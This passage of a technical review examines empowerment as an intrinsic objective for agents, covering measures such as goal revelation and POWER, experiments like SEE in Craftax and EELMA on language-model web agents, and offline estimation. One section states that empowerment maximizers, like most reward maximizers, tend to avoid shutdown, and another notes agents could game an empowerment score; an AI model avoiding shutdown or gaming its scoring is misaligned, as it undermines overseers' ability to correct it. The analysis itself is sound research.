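Each gap has a different cause. The minimum is below the revelation because Fano's inequality covers the worst case, in which the observer makes mistakes without knowing it, whereas here the observer can tell when the lift is stuck. The 0.81 bits between revelation and directed information come from the random use of the light. The last 0.19 bits are influence that the person could have had by using the light half the time. If the person had ignored the light, directed information would have equalled goal revelation, as it does whenever someone pursues each goal by a fixed policy.

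Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a lower bound on revelation that holds even when goals overlap. It comes from comparing how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often the resulting path would satisfy a goal picked at random. In the lift, these rates are 90% and 45%, so revelation is at least 0.65 bits. An observer can estimate both rates from records of what people wanted and got, without having to know what would have happened if they had wanted something else.

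The work is a single preprint. According to its disclosure, a language model did the mathematical derivations and wrote the code, and the human authors take responsibility for the result. The proofs are short, though, and use standard inequalities.

### Why the inequalities don't reverse

High empowerment doesn't imply that anyone can attain a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. An assistant decides which of two sets of controls works. One set opens the rooms, and the other operates a board of seven switches unrelated to the person's goals.

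| Working controls | Empowerment, bits | Goal revelation, bits | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |
| Switches | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The rooms allow 13 paths, since the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of three steps, or enter none. The switches allow 512 paths, since at each of the three steps the person can choose one of seven switches or wait. Adding switches or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large. The 2005 definition gives the same order, with 5 end states for the rooms and 64 for the switches.

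This resembles the earlier panel of ten switches, but now the useless control replaces something the person needs. The result depends on which goals are counted. If every state of the board could be a goal, the switches would deserve a high score. POWER also depends on this choice. With independent uniform rewards for all states, a patient agent has a POWER of about 0.99 with the switches and 0.83 with the rooms, so POWER ranks the switches higher too. The disagreement in this case is between measures that treat every state as a possible goal and one that starts from a shorter list of things people want, rather than between bits and rewards.

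High goal revelation doesn't imply success either. Suppose someone swaps the wiring of the lift's two buttons, and the person keeps pressing the button for the floor they want. They never reach that floor, but an observer who knows about the wiring can infer their goal as well as before, because a trip to the café means that they wanted the shop. Goal revelation stays at 0.90 bits and empowerment doesn't change, while both capabilities fall from 90% to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that any such rearrangement preserves goal revelation, so a formula based on goal revelation alone can't guarantee that people attain any of their goals.

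The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed, but someone who noticed the swap would start pressing the other button and recover a 90% success rate. POWER stays the same after the swap because it is calculated for an agent that already knows the best policy. The example therefore shows a loss of power only for people who don't know about the wiring or can't adapt to it.

### How often the measures agree in random environments

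Those cases were built to make the measures disagree, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome is a goal, and for each goal the person takes the action most likely to achieve it. The person acts for only one step, and ζ is 1.

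The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497, and B, the minimum calculated from individual power, was 0.274. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice empowerment. The inequalities allow this because only B has to be below empowerment. Most of the information about the goal was lost because the outcomes were noisy. In a third of the states, two goals also called for the same action, so no observer could have told them apart.

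| Comparison | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and B | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and B | 0.58 | Not reported |

B rises with individual power, so the two rank the states identically. A correlation of 0.58 means empowerment and individual power put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated measures. Two measures would agree on the best of 50 states 2% of the time by chance, so 42% and 58% show a strong relationship. When the top states differed, the difference in rank was usually small. On average, the state with the highest B was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

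However, the design favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches, and no one has swapped the buttons. Even so, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulations also cover only a single step, so they don't test whether an agent can stay where it arrives, the factor that caused the disagreement on Turner's graph.

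### Which inferences are valid

A person who can reliably attain many separate goals has high empowerment. If they can attain each of 16 goals 90% of the time, and no path satisfies two of the goals, their empowerment must be at least 3.14 bits. This bound applies to closed-loop empowerment over whole paths, measured over the same number of steps as the goals.

Low empowerment therefore limits what anyone can attain. With zero bits, the average chance of success over N such goals can't exceed 1/N, however clever the person is. With 1 bit and 16 goals, it can't exceed about 49%. If the 16 goals are also the only possible outcomes of a single choice, the best policy achieves an average of at least 12.5%. One bit of empowerment is compatible with a wide range of success rates, so a state with slightly more empowerment than another can easily be worse for attaining goals.

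To infer from the power-seeking theorems what an empowerment maximizer will do, one needs to know more about the environment. Empowerment and POWER do agree in one important case. Suppose nothing is random, and from each state the agent can reach some number R of states within the horizon, settle permanently in any of them, and reach no others later. Empowerment by end states is then log₂ R. With independent uniform rewards, POWER approaches R/(R + 1) as the agent becomes more patient. Both rise with R, so they rank states identically. They disagree in Turner's left room because the agent can't settle in the upper state.

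Permanent shutdown ranks last, or ties for last, under either measure. It has zero bits of empowerment, and with independent, identically distributed rewards no state has less POWER. An empowerment maximizer therefore tends to avoid shutdown, as the theorems show most reward maximizers do. But if both of its options leave it running, the theorems don't show which one it will choose.

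## Whether maximizing empowerment produces competent behaviour in large environments

Only experiments can show what an empowerment maximizer does when all its options leave it running. Until recently, nearly all such experiments used grids, pendulums and other simple systems, usually with an exact model of the dynamics. These systems offer few chances to gather resources, build things or fight off enemies, so experiments in them can't show whether an agent would do these things for the sake of control.

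The most direct test so far is *Scaling Empowered Agents*, an October 2026 preprint in which Ji and colleagues maximize empowerment in much larger simulated environments.

### How SEE works

Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies. A skill policy learns a repertoire, much as DIAYN and METRA do. A seeking policy learns to reach states where that repertoire has the most distinguishable effects. Training repeats these steps:

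1. The seeking policy acts for a fixed number of steps and stops in some state s₀.
2. The program draws a random code z and runs the corresponding skill from s₀ for the rest of the episode.
3. A skill classifier learns to guess z from s₀ and a state that the skill reached some random number of steps later.
4. The skill policy learns from a reward that is high when the classifier recognizes z.
5. To estimate the empowerment of a state, the program predicts the discounted reward of eight random skills started there and takes the average. This estimate is the seeking policy's reward.

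In theory, the estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues also prove that with a perfect classifier and ideal policy updates, the information that skills carry from a given state never falls from one round to the next. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet these conditions.

The two policies depend on each other, since the seeking policy takes the agent to places where its skills work, and the agent practises its skills in those places. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the usual starting point, the agent still learned meaningful skills, but the seeking policy no longer reliably found good places to use them.

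### The arena, the ball and the blocks

Three of the tests use simulated robots with continuous movements. In each, the seeking policy acts for 100 steps, then a skill acts for the next 300.

| Task | What counts towards empowerment | Seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a walled arena | All 42 state variables | Walks to the centre and stays there | Walk outwards in different directions |
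| Ant robot with a football | The ball's position | Walks up to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper with three blocks in a corner | The blocks' positions | Moves behind the blocks and waits | Knock them in different directions |

These results held on average over five training runs, each tested in 128 randomized episodes. Ji and colleagues compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with Latent-GCE. Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable in training, and its ant hardly moved in either task. With Latent-GCE, the ant stood still in the first task. In the second, it sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the ball could move in few directions. Both methods disturbed the blocks but did not keep the gripper close to them.

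The comparison may be unfair to the older methods. Neither Latent-GCE nor Mohamed and Rezende's method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote the missing parts. When they checked their versions on a pendulum and a ball in a box, only Latent-GCE found the most empowered states. They describe this pattern as similar to the one Zhao and colleagues reported. The older methods also used open-loop empowerment and a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made SEE work.

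Walking to the middle of an arena is evidence that SEE can find empowered states, but it isn't much of an achievement. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), a companion preprint, explains why such states tend to be central. Suppose random skills started from a doorway reach a certain cell on one attempt in eight, but the right skill reaches it on one in two. Choosing that skill cuts the expected number of attempts from eight to two, a factor of four, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Potential empowerment is the average of these logarithms under the best possible skills. It is therefore high where the agent can quickly reach very different places, but only by committing to a direction.

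In one grid experiment, empowerment was highest in a narrow opening between two areas when the agent looked far enough ahead. In another, a key opened extra areas, and the agent fetched it before going to the middle of the room.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* also connects empowerment to competence. It proves that if a world has finitely many states, and each state's reward is drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, the expected reward of an agent's best skill has a lower bound proportional to the information its skills carry. This bound is weak. If an agent has 100 skills that each take it straight to a different one of 100 states and keep it there, its best skill earns about 2.5 standard deviations more than the average state, but the theorem guarantees only 0.23.

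The theorem also doesn't imply that a state with more empowerment is better. Suppose one position lets an agent choose reliably between two outcomes, giving it 1 bit of empowerment. Another lets it aim at any of three outcomes, but it succeeds only 80% of the time and otherwise gets one of the other two at random, giving it 0.66 bits. If the outcomes have independent rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the best skill earns 0.56 on average in the first position and 0.59 in the second.

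Even the weak guarantee fails in continuous worlds, because any number of perfectly distinguishable skills could end within a millimetre of each other. A reward that changes smoothly with position would then be almost the same for all of them.

SEE faced this problem in practice. Ji and colleagues added noise to the states that the classifier learned from, so that tiny differences no longer counted. They also scored each skill by how far it moved in a learned direction, as contrastive successor features does. When they replaced this score with a more flexible one, the ant's estimated empowerment rose but its behaviour got worse. In the football task, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version. A rising estimate is therefore not enough to show that an agent has gained useful control.

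### Gathering, building and surviving

Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the game Crafter, is the test that gives an agent the most room to show competence. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which a player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights monsters. The agent observes only the player's surroundings, encoded as 1,345 numbers, and chooses from 17 actions. The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, but SEE's agent gets no reward for them.

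After a billion training steps, the agent unlocked an average of 7 to 8 achievements per episode across five training runs. The best earlier intrinsic-reward method that Ji and colleagues cite reached about 5.5 with the same number of steps.

In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, different skills made a pickaxe, collected stone, built a furnace, planted a sapling, slept or defeated an enemy. Estimated empowerment rose while the seeking policy gathered materials and fell as the skills used them. An agent driven only by empowerment would keep accumulating options without using them. SEE avoids this because its designers set a timer that switches control to a skill after 100 steps, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop.

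The agent also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it surrounded itself at night with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house. For comparison, they trained a second agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. The second agent learned to survive but not to craft anything complex. They report no figures for this comparison, but the result is plausible because tools are mostly unnecessary for staying alive in Crafter.

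Researchers had long predicted these behaviours from the theory, and the agent learned them without a model of the game. It is less clear whether they come from maximizing empowerment.

The designers counted only the inventory towards empowerment, meaning the 12 kinds of material and tool the agent can carry. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could gain control over its health by learning to injure itself. This restriction is sensible, but it gives the agent a lot of information about what matters. An agent with five pieces of wood can keep them or turn them into various things, and each choice leaves a different inventory, so gathering materials raises empowerment almost by definition. The restriction also affects the score, because 16 of the game's 22 achievements consist of collecting a material, making a tool or placing an object, all of which change the inventory.

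This also makes the house harder to interpret. Placing a plant uses up a sapling and placing a table uses up wood, so an agent could place either one just to change its inventory. Protection from monsters would then be a side effect. Ji and colleagues show the house from one training run and selected pictures of building from the other four, but they don't report how often the agent built at night or whether building helped it survive.

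The skill policy's reward also measured something other than empowerment for much of the training. It has the form

r = f(s₀, s′, z) − λ log [average of exp f(s₀, s′, z′) over 1,024 codes z′]

where f is the classifier's score for a skill. With λ = 1, the reward gives a lower bound on the information. With λ = 0, it encourages the agent to make large changes in the direction that the code specifies. This is the same second term that stopped Zheng and colleagues' agents from discovering skills when they put it back. Ji and colleagues therefore started with λ = 0 to encourage exploration and gradually raised it to 1. They also tried leaving it fixed.

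| λ during training | Achievements per episode | Estimates empowerment by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | More than 9 | No |
| Raised from 0 to 1 | 7 to 8 | Yes |
| 1 throughout | Far fewer | Yes, but the estimate stays low |

The version with the most achievements thus used a reward that never measured empowerment. In the main version, λ had reached only 0.4 after a billion steps, so its reward wasn't yet the lower bound on empowerment either. Rewarding large changes may explain much of the agent's progress.

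Because empowerment is conditional on the starting state, the program estimated it in Craftax-Classic by copying states of the game and trying new skills from each copy. This added 0.9 simulated steps for every step that Ji and colleagues counted, so SEE used nearly twice as much simulation as the billion steps they reported. The method also requires a world that a program can copy, so it can't be used on a physical robot.

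The alternative is to train the classifier on any two states from the same run of a skill. This measures joint information, which includes what the first state already reveals about the skill. For example, an ant that is already far north is probably running a northward skill, even if it can no longer turn. In Craftax-Classic, the joint version still unlocked many achievements, but its empowerment estimate collapsed. With the ant, the conditional version failed because the classifier fitted tiny changes and the robot hardly moved. Ji and colleagues therefore used the joint version for the robots and the conditional one for the game. SEE is workable, but it is not yet a single method that designers could apply unchanged to new environments.

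### When several agents want control

In a shared world, one agent's actions can reduce another's control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, an April 2026 preprint, models this by treating other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. The program cycles through the agents, finding the best distribution of actions for each while holding the others fixed, until no agent can gain by changing its distribution. Each agent then acts to increase its own empowerment.

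The simplest experiment joins the tips of two motorized pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent controls the motor of one pendulum, and only that pendulum's angle counts towards the agent's empowerment. Neither agent is programmed to dominate or cooperate. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and stay there while the tendon holds the other back. If the motors are similar in strength, both pendulums can reach the top, although each agent usually has less empowerment than a dominant one would.

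When one agent maximizes the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other agent can get upright with a motor too weak to do so alone. The definition of success was generous, though, since a pendulum counted as upright if it was within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical.

The larger experiment simulates 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the same way as their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all end up heading in the same direction, and each loses most of its control over its heading. When each agent maximizes its control over its heading, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a separate run with 100 agents, 99 maximize the empowerment of a single leader. These 99 line up with each other while the leader moves the opposite way.

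These experiments show that empowerment can produce organized groups, but not that the groups are competent at any task. The researchers contrast their flock with earlier work in which each agent maximized the number of different views it could reach. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction, as real flocks do. Both methods keep options open, but they led to nearly opposite behaviour, largely because they counted different things as options. The agents also used known equations of motion, so having many agents did not make the learning problem large.

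### Whether people explore for control

If empowerment explained how people explore, that would be a reason to expect it to work in rich environments. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones, up to a total of 720. Only 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything. The game gives no external reward, yet players tried 158 combinations on average.

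The study measures an element's empowerment by how many other elements it can help to create. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. This measure is a count of options, not a channel capacity. Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had a higher count, a pattern that simulated random play did not show. They were also more likely to keep playing after discovering elements with high counts. Recent successes on their own made them less likely to continue, so a run of success doesn't explain why they kept playing.

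But a player who only wants to discover as many elements as possible also has a reason to prefer "human" to "alien", because "human" leads to more discoveries. We therefore can't tell from the data whether players want the options themselves or the discoveries they lead to. When Brändle and colleagues removed the meanings of the elements in an experimental version of the game, the effect of empowerment disappeared. Without names such as "clay" and "life", players had no way to guess which combinations would be useful. This suggests that people recognize options by relying on years of knowledge, which an agent trained from scratch doesn't have.

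Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of Crafter in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, so their results are closer to those of SEE. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes without a goal. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average, and children more than 1,300. The researchers also trained agents for a million steps each, rewarding each one for the variety of states it visited, for novelty or for the game's achievements.

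Adults explored further than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure. Adults' achievements correlated with empowerment, the variety of states visited, and information gain, a measure of how new the player's actions were. Children's overall achievements correlated with only the first two. An earlier preprint by Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), with nearly the same title, had found no clear link between achievements and information gain in adults either. The newer result weakens the case that empowerment explains adult exploration better than curiosity does.

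The way the study calculates empowerment may also produce some of the correlation. It estimates one-step empowerment in each state from the player's own record and adds up the results over all states. Actions that the player never tried count as uncontrolled. A player who reaches more states and tries more actions there will therefore tend to get a higher total, whatever their motive. That could also explain why the total rose steadily during play. The novelty-seeking agents scored higher on empowerment than the children, although they were not rewarded for control.

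Lidayan and colleagues didn't train an agent to maximize empowerment, because calculating it at this scale took too much computation. SEE now makes it possible to compare such an agent with the adults, but its published results don't support that comparison. The adults played a modified game with five fewer actions, and they already knew what an axe was for. SEE's agent started without such knowledge and had several hundred thousand times as much practice.

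### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep SEE's skills and networks but change the seeking policy's reward. One group of agents would receive the empowerment estimate as its reward, and other groups would receive rewards for survival, novelty or varied inventories. All groups would get the same amount of simulation, including any copied states. If the agents that maximized empowerment gathered and built no more than those that sought varied inventories, the choice of inventory as the sensor would explain their behaviour better than empowerment.

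The experiment should also include useless things that the agent can control, such as a panel of switches, and count them towards empowerment along with everything else the agent perceives. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a shelter, then record how often agents build one with and without monsters nearby, and whether they die sooner when the game prevents building. If agents in most training runs left the panel, built mainly when monsters were near and lived longer as a result, that would be strong evidence that maximizing empowerment produces competence. If they stayed at the panel, any competence seen without it would have come mostly from the designer's choice of what to count.

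An equivalent test for people could separate control from discovery by letting players choose between a tool that lets them decide which new object they get and one that produces just as many new objects at random. If players consistently preferred the first tool, even when all the objects were equally useful and they didn't need any particular one, that would show that they value control for its own sake.

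## Whether empowerment predicts or improves performance on set tasks

A designer with a particular task in mind may not care whether an agent builds shelters for the sake of control, but could still use empowerment to measure ability without a benchmark, to train an agent before choosing its task, or to guide exploration during a task. Each use needs its own evidence, because a score that ranks agents correctly can still be a bad training objective.

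### Measuring language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a description of its situation, such as the text of a web page, and replies with an action. Researchers normally test such agents by writing tasks and counting how many they complete. This takes a lot of work and misses any ability that no task covers. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose estimating the agents' effective empowerment from logs of what they did. Their method, EELMA, measures how much the current action A tells about a later state S₊:

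I(A; S₊ | s) = E[log p(s₊|s,a) − log p(s₊|s)]

The number of steps between the action and S₊ is random, and short gaps are more likely than long ones. A text-embedding model first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. Using the InfoNCE method, two networks then learn to match states with their real futures, once with the action included and once without it. Subtracting the score without the action from the score with it removes whatever the current state predicts by itself, which is the correction needed in Belikov's locked-rooms example. But the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound, so EELMA can overestimate or underestimate empowerment.

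Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on two small games, a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, where they could also calculate empowerment by counting transitions. EELMA's estimates closely matched the calculated values. When the researchers reworded the observations at random, counting failed because it treated each wording as a new state. Its typical error was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 on the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

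They then changed the agents and compared empowerment with average discounted reward, which counts a success for less the longer it takes.

- Without instructions to reason step by step before acting (chain of thought), empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.
- When agents could see their last three responses, empowerment in the puzzle rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.
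- Larger models scored higher in the Qwen2.5 family, but not clearly so in the Gemma and Llama families. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o-mini.
- With more boxes or disks, the agents fell further below the maximum possible empowerment, and their rewards fell too.

Across these changes, agents with more empowerment generally earned more reward.

### Web tasks and the choice of yardstick

The larger test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites with tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on four of its sites. They reported correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward on three of the sites, and found no relationship on the fourth, a shopping site. The last column of the table gives the correlation between empowerment and the plain success rate, calculated from their published averages.

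| Site | Success rate (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3) | Empowerment, bits (same order) | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 14%, 12% | 0.42, 0.51, 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Shopping administration | 9%, 15%, 17% | 0.36, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Reddit | 5%, 14%, 17% | 0.42, 0.71, 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping | 16%, 13%, 15% | 0.50, 0.69, 0.55 | −0.11 | −0.99 |

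o3 succeeded more often than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, yet it had less empowerment on all four. It usually took more steps to succeed, which lowers its discounted reward. EELMA also gives more weight to the near future, so the shared preference for speed probably accounts for part of the agreement.

Each correlation is computed from only three models, so none of them, including the −0.99, is strong evidence. On the shopping site, the best and worst models differ by five tasks out of 187. The models are also old, and none completed more than 18% of the tasks on any site, so it is unknown whether the relationship holds for agents that usually succeed.

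Song and colleagues suggest that difficulty reasoning about prices limited the agents on the shopping site more than lack of control did, since empowerment there was already fairly high. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the score reflects how well an agent gets around a website, but not always whether it understands what it finds.

### Why the score makes a poor target

Song and colleagues support their measure with a theorem, adapted from earlier work, in which effective empowerment sets a minimum on the average reward over random goals. The theorem assumes that the agent tends to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, whatever the reward is. This amounts to assuming that the agent is competent, so we can't use the theorem to find out whether an unknown agent is.

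Suppose an agent stands at a junction with two exits and receives a random instruction to take one of them. The estimator takes the agent's position and actions as input, but not the instruction.

| Behaviour | Information, bits | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the exit in the instruction | 1 | 100% |
| Picks an exit at random and sticks to it | 1 | 50% |
| Always takes the other exit | 1 | 0% |
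| Always goes left | 0 | 50% |

If the estimator could see the instruction as well, the perfect agent would score zero, because nothing about its action would be uncertain.

Weak agents seldom behave like those in the second and third rows. They usually get stuck in loops or attempt forbidden moves, which lowers both their empowerment and their success. The correlation can therefore be real among agents trained for other purposes. But an agent trained to raise its EELMA score would have no reason to prefer the behavior in the first row to that in the second. The correlation supports using EELMA, with some caution, to compare agents that weren't trained on the score, but not using the score as a reward.

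EELMA may be more useful for finding important moments in a log. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shopping administration site and hid the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA's empowerment estimate averaged 0.365 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.127 bits when it typed invalid ones, though EELMA had no labels to tell them apart. The true average for an action can't be negative, so some of the gap is estimation error. Still, a monitor could use such a score to pick out actions for a person to check.

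### Preparing an agent for unknown goals

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, a preprint by Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), tests whether training a policy to seek empowerment prepares it for later tasks. The program first calculates the empowerment of every cell in a grid world and trains a policy with those values as rewards. It then continues training the same policy with a new reward for reaching a goal cell.

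With a horizon of 32 steps, nearly every cell on their grid scored the same. Schneider and colleagues therefore add up the empowerment at all horizons, with less weight on longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

They found that results depended heavily on the horizon when they used a single one, but hardly at all on λ, which they set to 0.95. Using the sum still involves a judgement about how much time the agent will have. In the earlier example of two rooms joined by a doorway, discounted empowerment with λ = 0.95 ranks the centre of a room above the doorway, although the agent can reach more cells from the doorway for any horizon from four to nine steps.

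The benefit depended on the learning algorithm. REINFORCE, a basic method that learns from the total reward of each run, gained the most.

| Algorithm | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a correction for noise | Learned new goals from less data |
| Actor-critic | Same, but with a smaller gain |
| DQN | Learned somewhat faster and reached a better final result |
| PPO | No clear gain and no harm |

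Schneider and colleagues show the savings in data as learning curves. For REINFORCE and actor-critic, they did 835 fine-tuning runs with each algorithm, covering every possible goal. They suggest that pre-training makes learning less noisy, which would explain why it adds little to PPO, a method that already has strong noise reduction. They expect larger gains in complex environments but tested only on grids. In the version with random slips, they report results only for REINFORCE, which again learned faster after pre-training.

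They also compared two kinds of pre-training. They read the least-regret theorem as favouring the policy that attains the channel capacity, which spreads the agent evenly over the places it can reach. A policy that heads for the most empowered cells did better, although both beat an untrained one. This adds to the earlier doubts about whether the theorem captures how hard it is for a real learning algorithm to adapt.

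The main comparison was with agents that had no pre-training, and a policy trained only to walk to the middle of the map might have helped as much. The program also needed a complete model of the grid to calculate the empowerment values, and with that model it could have planned a route to any goal without learning. The experiment shows that the values contain useful information about where to start, but a designer would save data overall only if estimating them took little data.

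### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

A preprint by Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimates empowerment from old recordings, without a model of the environment or any new interaction. This is difficult because the recordings show what an earlier agent did but not which skill it was trying to carry out, so they can't be used to train a skill classifier.

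Their solution is to learn where 50 imaginary skills would lead. Let p_z(s₊|s,a) be the probability that a randomly chosen future state is s₊ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows skill z. This obeys a recursion:

p_z(s₊|s,a) = (1 − γ)·[1 if s₊ = s, otherwise 0] + γ E[p_z(s₊|s′)]

With γ = 0.99, the chosen state has a 1% chance of being the present one, and otherwise it comes from the future of the next state s′. A network can learn from single recorded steps to predict the chosen state, even if nobody ever ran the skill from start to finish. Training improves these predictions while changing the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The amount of information the finished skills carry is the estimate of the state's empowerment.

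Garg and colleagues add a little noise to the skills' actions for the same reason that earlier methods added noise to outcomes. Without this noise, 50 skills whose paths never crossed would score 5.59 bits even if the paths were only a millimetre apart.

The true values are unknown in these environments, so the estimates were judged by eye. For a simulated ant with a football, the estimate was highest near the ball. In a maze it was highest at the junctions, and in a maze with teleporters it fell sharply at the teleporter entrances, because the agent can't control where it comes out. Four older estimators, adapted to recorded data, did worse. The best of them, an adaptation of EELMA, captured only the coarse pattern.

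The estimates depend on what the recordings contain. In one set, the ant did little near the ball except dribble it. When the penalty for departing from the recordings was ten times larger than usual, all the skills produced dribbling too, and the map had a low point at the ball instead of a peak. An inaccurate estimate from narrow data can therefore look the same as a lack of control.

### Visiting good places without staying there

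Garg and colleagues then used the estimates to help agents explore during tasks whose only reward comes from reaching a goal. Adding empowerment to the reward at every step could keep an agent from going to the goal. Suppose empowerment is 3 bits at a junction and 1 bit in every corridor cell. In ten steps, an agent that stays at the junction collects 30 bits, whereas one that passes through it on the way to a goal collects 12. The agent will stay at the junction unless the reward for reaching the goal is greater than the difference of 18.

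Garg and colleagues avoid this by crediting every step with the highest empowerment reached anywhere in the same run. In the example, each step of both runs gets 3 bits, so leaving the junction doesn't reduce the credit, while each step of a run that never visits the junction gets 1 bit. The maximum has to cover past steps as well as future ones, because a maximum over future steps alone would fall as soon as the agent left the junction. The bonus doesn't indicate which way to go after the junction, so the task reward has to guide the agent from there. They also reduce the bonus steadily to zero over the first half of training.

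The experiments compared agents with and without the bonus on nine combinations of task and recorded data. The base agent used contrastive RL, which learns to reach goals by predicting which states lead to which. It also learned from the recorded data.

| Task | Recordings with a gain from the bonus | Recordings with no clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm moves a cube | Purposeful, very noisy | None |
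| An ant crosses a maze | Long purposeful runs, short fragments | Near-random wandering |
| A point crosses a maze with teleporters | Short fragments | Long purposeful runs |
| An ant pushes a ball to a goal | None | Long purposeful runs, short fragments |

In the five combinations with a gain, agents learned faster and succeeded more often. In the other four, they did about as well as without the empowerment bonus. On the cube and both mazes, the bonus also improved agents that already had a novelty bonus, so empowerment seems to provide something that novelty doesn't.

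These are averages over five training runs. The comparison somewhat favours the bonus, because Garg and colleagues tried three weights for each combination and reported the best, whereas the base agent had no weight to choose. The best weight was 10 for the purposeful cube recordings, where 3 helped only slightly and 30 did worse than 10, but they chose 30 for the noisy recordings of the same task. A designer with a new task would therefore have to search for the weight, which would use up some of the data that the bonus saves.

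### Control over objects and tools

In tasks that involve handling objects, a designer can measure the agent's empowerment over an object's position alone. This object empowerment is zero until the agent can affect the object, so it rewards the agent for getting into a position to do so. It could also encourage tool use. Suppose a robot can reach a block only with a hook, and can then drag the block to any of eight places. If the horizon is too short to include fetching the hook, the robot's object empowerment rises from zero to 3 bits once it has the hook in hand. This rewards the robot for picking up the hook even if the task reward comes only when the block reaches its target.

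But the robot has to discover the hook's use before the signal can help. With a short horizon, object empowerment is zero until the robot holds the hook, so it gives the robot as little guidance as the task reward does. With a horizon long enough to include fetching the hook, object empowerment is already at its full 3 bits before the robot moves, so picking up the hook does not increase it.

Garg and colleagues' results bear on the simpler case of handling an object directly, without a tool, although their estimator counts the whole state. With the ball, the estimate rose as the ant approached and fell when it kicked the ball away, yet the bonus gave no clear gain on that task. Evidently, the agent was not limited by a failure to recognize that the ball matters. With the cube, the estimate rose as the gripper closed on it but fell while the arm carried it, because the gripper had to stay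 shut. A plain bonus would therefore have discouraged carrying, one of the two ways to do the task. The bonus based on each run's maximum did not discourage carrying, and it helped with both sets of recordings.

### Rewarding the task and control together

An older approach puts both aims into one objective. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, maximize

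E[ Σ γᵗ ( α R(s,a) + β log [p(a|s′,s) / π(a|s)] ) ]

The first term is the task reward, and the second is the variational empowerment reward with an exact decoder. Setting β to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and setting α to zero gives an agent that adds up its one-step information over the future. Although the decoder and the policy depend on each other, Leibfried and colleagues prove that each state has a unique best value and that repeated updates converge to it.

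Leibfried and colleagues tested two versions on simulated robots, with ten training runs each. One optimized the joint objective, and the other added learned empowerment values to the reward of an existing method, soft actor-critic. Both learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. The joint version also improved early learning on the Ant, and the added reward helped on a hopping robot and a humanoid. Neither was consistently better than soft actor-critic alone. They explain that reward and empowerment can conflict if a task's highest rewards are in states with little empowerment.

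Another possible reason is that the empowerment term had little to add. If nothing is random and every action leads to a different next state, the decoder can always identify the action, so log p(a|s′,s) is zero and the empowerment term reduces to −log π(a|s). This rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, which soft actor-critic already does. Simulated robots come close to meeting these conditions.

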